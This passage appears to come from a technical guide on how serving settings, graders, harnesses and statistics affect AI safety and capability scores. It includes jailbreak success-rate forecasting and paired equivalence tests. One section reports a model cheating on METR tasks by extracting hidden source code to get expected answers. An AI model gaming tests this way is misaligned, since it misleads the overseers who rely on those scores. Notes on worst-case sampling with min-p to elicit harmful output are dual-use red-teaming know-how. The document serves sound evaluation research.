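
The beta model implies that every prompt will eventually succeed, because the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks towards zero. A model might refuse some requests every time, so predictions far beyond the study's 1,000 attempts would be unreliable. The grader also judged each attempt separately, so false alarms accumulate as attempts increase. For the letter-altering attack on Llama-3.1-8B, changing the grader lowered the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts from 97.6% to 88.0%, a larger difference than SABER's error in any of the 12 combinations.

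Attackers can also try many different prompts once each. If prompt i has probability p(i), the chance of at least one harmful answer among n prompts is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)),

and a few prompts with a high p often contribute most of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how high p will get as the number of prompts grows. In most of their experiments they calculated the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful output, which lets them measure values of p too small to show up in a sample of answers. They rescaled these values, fitted a straight line to the ten highest and extended it.

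Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000 gave a result within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of the misuse forecasts. A factor of ten is too coarse for comparing two similar models, but a developer can still use the forecast to judge whether a failure is likely to appear after a thousand requests or a million. The forecast relies on only ten values, so a different sample of prompts can change it noticeably. The version of the method that takes less compute needs access to token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide.

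### Output limits and reasoning budgets

A limit on output length can cut off an answer the model would have finished, or prevent the model from doing the work an answer requires. Both may change the score by the same amount, but only the second changes what the model can do.

Cutting off an answer loses evidence. Howard and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens and Larsen at 512. A limit of 128 is usually enough to recognise a refusal, but it may be too short for judging harm, because a model can fill it with warnings and give the instructions afterwards. A cut-off answer can also look harmful when the model starts to help and then declines, though this seems to be less common. In Howard and colleagues' study, only 4.3% of the refusals missed by a check of opening words began as if complying.

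The grader's rules also affect the direction of the error. Broadwater's instructions to the grader give incomplete or cut-off sentences that don't form coherent thoughts as an example of gibberish, which APST counts as a failure. A short output limit could therefore make a model look worse on APST and better on a dangerous-capability test.

Truncation is easy to check for because engines normally record whether an answer ended with the model's end marker or hit the length limit. A tester can rerun the truncated answers with a higher limit, then grade each new answer both in full and cut at the old limit. Any difference between the two labels comes from the missing text or the grader, because the two versions are identical up to the cut.

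A reasoning budget limits how many tokens a reasoning model can generate before it answers. Each extra token involves another pass through the model's layers and can build on earlier tokens, so a larger budget may let the model solve a problem that it would otherwise fail. If a model needs 20,000 tokens to plan how to break into a test computer, it will fail with a budget of 5,000. That result is accurate for a service that enforces the same budget, but it understates the risk if anyone can download the model's weights and run it without a budget.

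Jones and colleagues cite research in which more computation during answering improved outputs and could also make models harder to jailbreak. If both effects hold for the model under test, cutting its computation budget would lower its dangerous-capability score and raise its attack success rate. A tester should run both kinds of metric at several budgets, including the one the service uses. Shortening long transcripts can't replace these runs, because some systems end the reasoning at the budget and make the model answer from what it has, and that answer doesn't appear in the longer transcript.

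### Greedy, default or worst-case sampling

How to sample depends on whether the claim is about the model's weights, a deployed service or any user who controls the settings. Jailbreak studies usually use greedy decoding, according to Beyer and colleagues. It needs only one answer per prompt and adds no sampling noise, so it is convenient for comparing two engines or two versions of a model. But it can give the same label to a prompt that produces a harmful answer 40% of the time and one that does so once in a million.

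Beyer and colleagues recommend taking several samples under realistic conditions and judging each one separately. For a service, this means sampling at its default temperature, which the tester should set explicitly because engines have different defaults. The result estimates how often ordinary users get harmful answers, but it can miss rare harm. If 100 attempts at a prompt produce nothing harmful, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Sampling at the default temperature also doesn't show how often users who can raise it would get harmful answers.

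Worst-case sampling tries a range of temperatures, with repeated attempts, to find any harmful answer. It suits a model that anyone can download, but it doesn't show how often harmful answers occur. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts counts the same as one that does so every time. The search should also try different rules for discarding unlikely tokens. At high temperatures, plain sampling often produces nonsense, which can make a model look safe. Newer rules such as min-p remove the least likely tokens and keep the text coherent, so an attacker can use temperatures that were once impractical.

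An operator can also make refusals depend less on temperature. Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, starts a greedy answer and returns it if it is a refusal. Otherwise, it discards that answer and samples normally. At temperature 2, this preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals, up from 91.9% without the gate, and it lengthened the typical wait for other answers by 2.2% to 4.3%. It can't help with prompts that the model answers harmfully under greedy decoding. Testers should leave the gate on when assessing a service that uses it and leave it out when testing the weights.

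With a limited budget, a tester can take one greedy answer and ten default samples for every prompt, then sample further from the prompts whose answers received different labels. Some of the further sampling should go to a random selection of the prompts that looked safe, because a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer per sample will produce none in ten samples about 90% of the time.

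## Graders, time limits and tool handling

A safety score can change even when every answer stays the same, because the grader has its own settings, such as the grading model, its instructions, its temperature and the server it runs on. Tests of agents have more settings. The tester sets up a computer for the agent to work on, with limited memory and time. A program called a harness passes messages between the agent, its tools and that computer, and controls how much the agent can see of its own earlier work.

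### Regrade, then regenerate

When a score moves, the tester can find the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. Running the new grader on the stored answers from the old run isolates the grader, because the answers are identical. Generating new answers and scoring them with the same grader then isolates the model and its serving stack. If S(A, G) is the score that grader G gives to a set of answers A, the total change splits into two parts:

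S(A₂, G₂) − S(A₁, G₁) = [S(A₁, G₂) − S(A₁, G₁)] + [S(A₂, G₂) − S(A₁, G₂)].

Suppose a model's attack success rate rises from 12% in March to 20% in June, but June's grader scores March's answers at 18%. The change of grader then accounts for six of the eight points and the change in answers for two. The tester should also run March's grader on June's answers. If the result is 14%, the change in answers is two points with either grader. If it is 19%, the change is seven points with March's grader but two with June's, and someone has to read the answers to find out why.

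Graders' scores and models' answers also vary when nothing has changed. To measure this variation, the tester needs to grade the same answers twice with the same grader and generate answers twice with the same settings.

Rerunning a whole benchmark mixes variation from the agent with variation from the grader. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools, 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. In each run, the agent attempted the tasks afresh, a language model wrote new marking criteria for each task, and a separate language model call applied them. Vaghasiya and colleagues say that isolating the grader would require rescoring fixed records of the agent's actions, both with fixed criteria and with rewritten ones.

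Replacing a language-model grader with a fixed rule removes the noise but not the errors. In one task that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, a user cancelled two reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the rule required "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Regrading would not reveal this error, because the rule gives the same wrong label every time. Across four benchmarks, human experts disagreed with the official label on 92 of 496 tasks.

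### How the grader's instructions change the score

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, graded one set of stored answers with 12 different grading prompts. Six models had each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the grading at temperature zero, and every grading prompt used the same definition of harm. Half of the prompts told the grader to judge each claim in an answer separately, and half asked for a single overall judgement. Half of each group also gave the grader the role of a safety expert. Each of the four resulting combinations had three versions that differed only in wording.

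| Model that answered | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Rewording alone changed the harmful rate by an average of 10.8 points across the six models, and all the differences between prompts together changed it by 13.4. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, but the order of models with closer rates depended on the prompt. Claude Sonnet scored as safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, less safe under two, and equal under one.

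Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points. These requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could change the overall rate by about 10 points. The rate varied by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. A tester concerned with those two categories should report them separately, since the overall rate may mostly reflect how the grader's prompt treats copyright.

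Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. The grader also returned unreadable verdicts in 4.6% of cases, but the main conclusions held when Zhang handled them in other ways.

Testers can grade each answer with several differently worded prompts to find labels that depend on the wording. In *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), researchers used three such prompts, accepted unanimous labels and settled the rest themselves. This still misses errors that all three prompts share. A second grader from another company and human labels on a sample of answers can catch some of these errors. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes both checks, on 250 and 185 stored answers respectively. The researchers also tried a detector that looks for set phrases, but it labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed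 most of the unsafe answers.

### The grader's own sampling and serving

A language-model grader can give different labels to the same answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

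Safety labels may be steadier than that. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order between trials, and the graders often favoured an answer because of its position. Some of the 13.6% therefore comes from the order of the answers, which isn't a factor when a grader labels a single answer as safe or unsafe.

Averages also move much less than individual labels. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation when a grader marked the same essay repeatedly, but lowering the temperature to zero shifted no grader's average severity by more than 9 points in 1,000. Repeated marking made the average more precise but did not correct the bias of a grader that was too harsh or too lenient.

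Grader noise matters more in a paired test because it creates flips. If a grader independently mislabels 3% of answers at random, grading the same 264 answers twice will produce about 15 flips. Manual review of Kadadekar's batching flips found such grading errors. Setting a grader's temperature to zero reduces the noise, but the tester has to do this for every grader. Larsen ran one grader at temperature zero and left the other at its default of 1, so some of the disagreements between the graders may be due to sampling.

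A hosted grader can change without notice in the same ways as any other hosted model. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which used a routing service to reach its graders, fixed one host for each grader, recorded which host answered each call, and repeated any call that went to a different host. It took these precautions mainly because of concerns about quantisation.

A host's content filter can also stop the grader from labeling an answer. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned no label for more than 10% of one safety benchmark for this reason. Dropping the missing labels can bias the score. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the filter blocks grading for 100 of those 200, the measured harmful rate is 11.1% instead of 20%.

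Putting several answers into one grading prompt saves money, but it lets the other answers influence each label. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested this by grading the same items in different groups, on tasks that included labelling harm. Labels flipped for 14% to 38% of the items that a grader was unsure about when it graded them alone, and for 6% to 21% of those it was sure about. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this, because the grader's prompt has changed. Preventing it requires grading each answer in its own prompt.

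### Memory and time limits in agent tests

An agent can fail a task because its computer ran out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment for which the benchmark recommends memory and processing limits. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded those limits, while the official leaderboard's system let containers exceed them briefly.

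Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended allowance, but the success rate barely changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the allowance and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. The rest came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

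The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allowance and a higher cut-off, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two limits differ only by noise. It also advises being sceptical of differences below 3 points between agents unless their set-ups match. Chance alone can produce differences of that size. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

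A time limit makes the score depend on the speed of the serving stack. In ten minutes, an agent can generate 36,000 tokens if its server produces 60 a second, but only 18,000 if it produces 30. A slower GPU, heavier traffic or batch-invariant kernels could therefore lower the score. Anthropic noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because its API was slower when busy, but didn't measure the effect. For a claim about the weights, the tester can limit tokens or steps instead of minutes. For a claim about a service, the limit should match the one the service enforces.

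Crashed tasks can also disappear from the total. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested two models, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Testers can measure how an agent copes with such faults by causing them on purpose. Researchers at Princeton University recommend this in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), their response to a US government guide to testing. In their study of 14 models, agents often recovered from timeouts and malformed replies but failed when someone reworded the instructions. Recovery may still use up time or steps, so testers have to compare scores with and without the faults to rule out an effect.

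### Tool requests that never reach the model

An agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something such as open a file. The harness sends the server a list of the available tools. The server adds this list to the model's prompt, then uses software called a parser to find calls in the model's text. If either step fails, the model seems not to have used a tool.

In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same request to small models on four serving programs. The table shows what each program did with its default settings, except that llama.cpp had its template option switched on.

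| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Returned text | Returned text | Rejected request | Returned text |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Returned tool call | Returned tool call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3 mini | Rejected request | Returned text | Rejected request | Returned text |
| Gemma 3 270M | Rejected request | Returned text | Not tested | Not tested |

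When Ollama rejected a request, the harness retried it and, when that failed, saved a generic error message as the model's response. An analyst who counted tool calls would have given Phi-3 a score of 0%, although the model never ran. In a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, the same mistake would make a model look perfectly safe.

Tang and Zheng advise testers to check first whether the server rejected the request or returned nothing, and then whether it has a suitable parser, before attributing a 0% rate to the model. Searching the raw text as well as the parser's output helps with the second check. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports searching both for more than 200 queries and finding no tool calls in either, which ruled out a parser fault.

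Instructions in the prompt can affect tool calls as much as the server does, and no single arrangement suited every model Tang and Zheng tested. When they added a written list of tools and the required format to the prompt, the rate of valid calls by Qwen2.5-Coder 3B rose from 23% to 82%. Llama 3.2 also reached 82% with these instructions, but fell to 44% when they removed the server's own tool handling and relied on text alone.

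The method of averaging also changed the results. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B made valid calls in 85% of all its turns, but the average of its rates in the eight episodes was 34%. Seven episodes ended within two turns, while one ran for 41 turns of repeated valid calls and so supplied most of the turns in the total. Across models and arrangements, the two methods differed by up to about 55 percentage points. Eight episodes per model are too few to rank the models, but the gap between methods is large enough that testers should choose one before seeing the results.

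### Two capability scores that depended on the test's rules

The next two cases involve capability scores. These matter for safety because developers set risk thresholds in terms of capability, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that capability measurements inform decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, and that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. If a score is too low, a developer could release a model without the safeguards it needs.

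ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) examined why OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

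In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published both results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. Its best score was 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. These two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at maximum effort in both harnesses, Astra still scored 62.7% in the standard one and 98.6% in the other.

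The standard harness gives a fair comparison between models, and the other harness shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but discarding an agent's reasoning could also lower its score on a test of hacking or AI research. A developer claiming that a model falls below a risk threshold should therefore test it in the harness in which it performs best.

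In the other case, METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and METR's estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

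| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The model's attempts were the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. Regenerating the attempts might have changed the estimates again, since METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

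METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

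## Testing whether a score stays the same across settings

Suppose a company serves a model on one inference engine and wants to move to a faster one. Its safety team has to find out whether the attack success rate will stay the same. Two runs on the same engine can give different totals, so running the benchmark once on each engine and comparing the totals isn't enough. A better test has six steps, and the team should write down its choices for the first two before it collects any answers.

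1. State the claim and fix the equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no difference.
2. List the settings that should not affect the score, given that claim, and choose which of them to vary.
3. Run the baseline setting at least three times to see how many labels flip when nothing has changed. This is the noise floor.
4. Send the same prompts under each of the other settings, use the same grader, and save every answer and label with its prompt's identifier.
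5. Compare each setting with the baseline prompt by prompt, and check whether the difference fits within the margin.
6. Read the answers whose labels flipped to find out how many of the flips are grading errors.

The margin should come from the decision that depends on the score. If a company has promised to keep harmful answers below 5% and the current rate is 3%, the margin has to be less than two percentage points, because a rise of two points would break the promise. Researchers often base the margin on the spread of their data instead. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set it at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because that was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points. A difference within a margin chosen this way is small compared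 with the noise, but it may still be more than a safety team can tolerate.

The baseline needs several runs because a single run can't show how much results vary from run to run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks that use language models as graders, used three runs for this reason. With only one answer per prompt in each setting, a tester can't tell whether the setting changed a prompt's label or the label would have changed anyway.

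Saving the identifiers takes almost no effort, and without them researchers can't run a paired test, which is the best analysis. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but no record linking a problem's result in one condition to its result in another. The researchers had to compare three run averages per condition instead. They note that a paired test would have been stronger and required no further model calls.

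The people who read the flipped answers shouldn't know which setting produced which answer. They should also read a random sample of pairs whose labels agreed, because a grading error can hide a flip as well as create one.

### Comparing labels prompt by prompt

Suppose the company sends 1,000 harmful prompts to the same weights on both engines and sorts the results into a table.

| | New engine: unsafe | New engine: safe |
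|---|---|---|
| Old engine: unsafe | 84 | c = 16 |
| Old engine: safe | b = 24 | 876 |

The old engine gave 100 unsafe answers (10.0%) and the new one 108 (10.8%). The 960 prompts whose labels agree cancel out, so the difference is (b − c)/N = (24 − 16)/1,000 = 0.8 percentage points.

If the engine has no effect on the overall rate, a flip is as likely to go towards "unsafe" as towards "safe", like the toss of a fair coin. The tester can therefore calculate how often 40 tosses would give 24 or more heads:

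p = P(X ≥ b), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses.

Here p is about 0.13, so chance would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, a version of a paired test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* for checking whether a faster or smaller version of a model has lost accuracy. The test looks for change in one direction only, so a tester who also wants to know whether the new engine made the model look safer should double the p-value, to about 0.27.

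An interval shows how large the difference might be. Each prompt contributes +1 to the difference if it flipped to unsafe, −1 if it flipped to safe, and 0 otherwise. The standard error, which measures how much the average of these values would vary from one set of prompts to another, is

SE = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/N] / N.

For the company this is 0.63 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, from about −0.2 to 1.8 points.

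If a tester ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.37 points and the interval would run from −1.4 to 3.0. This calculation allows for one engine having received harder prompts than the other. Both received the same ones, so it overstates the uncertainty and makes a real change easy to dismiss as noise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing typically makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be for a model that scores around 50% and has 10% of its labels flip.

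The exact test is too cautious when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and at most 100 pairs. The two-sided test has a 5% limit, but its rate averaged 2.0%, so it misses more real changes than it needs to. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts half the probability of the observed split. Its rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the company, the mid-p version lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.13 to 0.11.

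### How many labels flip after harmless changes

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Their baseline was the 16-bit model on vLLM with eight H100 GPUs, and they changed one thing at a time. In the table, p is the one-sided p-value for a loss of accuracy, with all the questions pooled.

| Change from the baseline | Labels that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
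|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 1.31% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Transformers library in place of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 | 0.79 |
| One GPU in place of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A100 GPUs in place of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit copy of the model (FP8) | 8.71% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored data | 9.03% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 | under 0.00001 |

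The first four changes should make no difference in theory, but they flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the labels. None caused a significant loss. The flips were very uneven across benchmarks. In the rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from a set of hard mathematics problems, so a noise floor measured on one benchmark is a poor estimate of the noise floor on another.

The two 8-bit versions show why a tester has to look at the direction of flips. Their flip rates are almost the same, but compared with the baseline, the FP8 copy lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106, while 8-bit attention lost 1,241 and gained 1,042. A rule that rejects any version with more than 5% of labels flipped, which Kübler and colleagues used for comparison, would reject both. A rule that allows any loss of up to two points would accept both, along with the 4-bit copy.

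Kübler and colleagues tried 4-bit copies of three models, and the test flagged all of them. Llama-3.3 70B's score fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, but a spot check on the Transformers library showed a much smaller drop, so the researchers suspect a bug in vLLM. The test can detect a change in score, but it takes another run to find out whether the weights or the engine caused it.

The study's smallest flagged loss on the 70B model was 0.29 points, with 8-bit attention. Of 20,282 questions, 453 changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, giving a p-value of 0.025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because another of the study's methods, which combines the results of separate benchmarks, gave a p-value of 0.076 for the same data. The study also made 17 such comparisons, so one p-value near 0.025 could easily arise by chance.

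All these figures come from capability tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The same arithmetic applies to refusals, but the flip rates may differ, so a safety tester has to measure the noise floor on the safety benchmark itself.

A negative control is a change known to leave risk unchanged, which testers use to count false alarms. The simplest is a rerun. Other easy ones are restarting the server, reordering the prompts and using another machine of the same type. Changing the engine is a negative control for a claim about the weights, but not for a claim about a service.

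The four controls in the table raised no alarms, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a test with a 50% false-alarm rate would also raise none about 6% of the time. Kübler and colleagues also simulated 1,000 experiments for each of many conditions with no real change, and the false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%, apart from small chance deviations. A safety team can check its own procedure with, say, 60 controls. About three alarms would be normal, and ten would suggest a mistake, such as counting related prompts as independent.

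### Showing that a difference is small enough

The company's p-value of 0.13 does not show that the score is the same on both engines. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that a test can fail to find a difference because any difference is negligible or because the test was too small or noisy to detect it. Kadadekar tested whether it matters which requests share a batch and found no overall effect, but the test could have missed a change of several points.

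Concluding that two things are equivalent because a test found no significant difference between them is an old and common mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers had claimed equivalence on this basis.

Claims about compressed language models have the same problem. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and its compressed copy on a particular task. In about 70% of them, the evaluation was too small to show either that the copy was worse or that it was within two points of the original. Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence, and none stated a margin in advance. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those the copy got different questions right, so a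 matching score did not prove equivalence.

No statistical method can show that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, short of testing the whole population. It is possible to show that the difference is smaller than a margin. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST, which Lakens (2017) sets out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. If d is the measured difference and m the margin, the tester calculates

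z(upper) = (m − d)/SE and z(lower) = (d + m)/SE.

A large z(upper) rules out a true difference of m or more, and a large z(lower) rules out one of −m or less. The tester can claim equivalence at the 5% level if both exceed 1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to lie between −m and m.

| Margin | z(upper) | p | z(lower) | p | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.90 | 0.03 | 4.43 | under 0.001 | Yes |
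| 1 point | 0.32 | 0.38 | 2.85 | 0.002 | Not shown |

If the company chose a margin of two points in advance, it can say that the new engine leaves the score unchanged. With a margin of one point it can't, because the interval reaches 1.8. Failing the test would mean that 1,000 prompts were too few to rule out a difference of more than a point, not that the engines differ by that much. If the company had ignored the pairing, its interval would have reached 3.0 points, and it would have failed at the two-point margin as well.

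A company that cares only about extra harm can use just the upper test, called a non-inferiority test. Passing it shows that any increase in harm from the new engine is smaller than the margin, but the engine could still make the model refuse much more often.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, compared the two languages with a margin of 10 points. Paired tests found a statistically significant difference for four of the 12 models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all 12 passed. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzle scores, but a safety team would probably not accept a rise of 4.8 points in harmful answers. Readers therefore need to see the margin as well as the result.

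The team can also report the smallest margin its data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did in a study of what models can report about their own computation. For the company, this margin is 1.84 points. Readers who have a different margin in mind can compare it with this figure, but the company still has to judge its own claim by the margin it fixed beforehand. If it could choose the margin after seeing the data, it could always choose one wide enough to pass.

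### What flips cost in sensitivity

Flips that cancel out leave the score where it was, but they make a real change harder to find. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. For a one-sided paired test at the 5% level, Kübler and colleagues give the approximation

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ × √(N/f)),

where δ is the true change in the score, f is the share of labels that flip, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

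Suppose the new engine raises the attack success rate by 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts and 4% of labels flipping, δ × √(N/f) is 0.015 × √25,000, or 2.37, and the power is about 77%. If 10% of labels flip, the expression falls to 1.5 and the power to 44%, so the test would miss the same increase more often than not.

The next table turns this into numbers of prompts. The first column of results assumes a true change of 1.5 points. The other two assume no true change, and use

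N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × f/m².

| Labels that flip | Prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point change | Prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points | Prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 550 | 430 | 1,710 |
| 4% | 1,100 | 860 | 3,430 |
| 10% | 2,750 | 2,140 | 8,560 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts. If the engines really do differ slightly, showing equivalence takes more prompts than the table lists, because the difference leaves less of the margin for noise. With 264 requests, the size of the MLCommons benchmark, and 4% of labels flipping, a tester needs a margin of at least 3.6 points to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

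Singh publishes similar planning figures for 11 families of capability benchmarks, but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282. Each of the two one-sided tests then has an 80% chance of passing, and the chance that both pass is only about 60%. Testers who want an 80% chance that both pass need about 39% more items than Singh lists. The number of items needed depends on how many labels flip, and hard benchmarks don't necessarily have more flips. The science benchmark GPQA needs about a third as many items as MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because compressed models flipped 4.8% of labels on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU.

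Repeated sampling can restore some of the lost sensitivity. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts each have a 50% chance of a harmful answer and the labels on the rest never change. Any two runs will disagree on about 50 prompts, so 5% of labels flip, and the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.8 points. Taking ten answers per prompt on each engine and comparing the averages lowers that minimum to about 0.6 points. If the tester knows which 100 prompts are unstable, sampling only those ten times would achieve nearly the same result and cost less.

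### Keeping only the prompts that flip

Kübler and colleagues go further and recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip. A prompt that gets the same label in both conditions adds nothing to b or c, so it takes time to run without providing evidence of a change. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which cut the set by almost half. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by a 4-bit copy and 89% of those caused by 8-bit attention.

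The score on the trimmed set no longer estimates how often the model gives harmful answers to requests of that kind. If the company kept 400 of its 1,000 prompts, including all 40 that flipped, the same eight extra harmful answers would raise the score by 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The margin would also have to rise from two points to five to still represent 20 prompts.

Trimming has a more serious drawback for a safety test, because it removes the prompts that the model had always refused. A faulty template or damaged weights could make the model start answering those prompts, and the trimmed set could miss the change. The trimmed set is therefore suitable for quickly screening several engines or kernels, but the tester should keep the full set for any published rate and for checking that the score responds when someone has deliberately made the model more dangerous.

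### Repeated answers and related prompts

Several answers to one prompt don't count as several prompts. Suppose a small test on a deterministic server gives six flips to unsafe and two to safe, for a p-value of 0.14. Repeating the test ten times adds no information because the answers are the same each time, but adding up the results raises the counts to 60 and 20 and lowers the p-value to below 0.0001.

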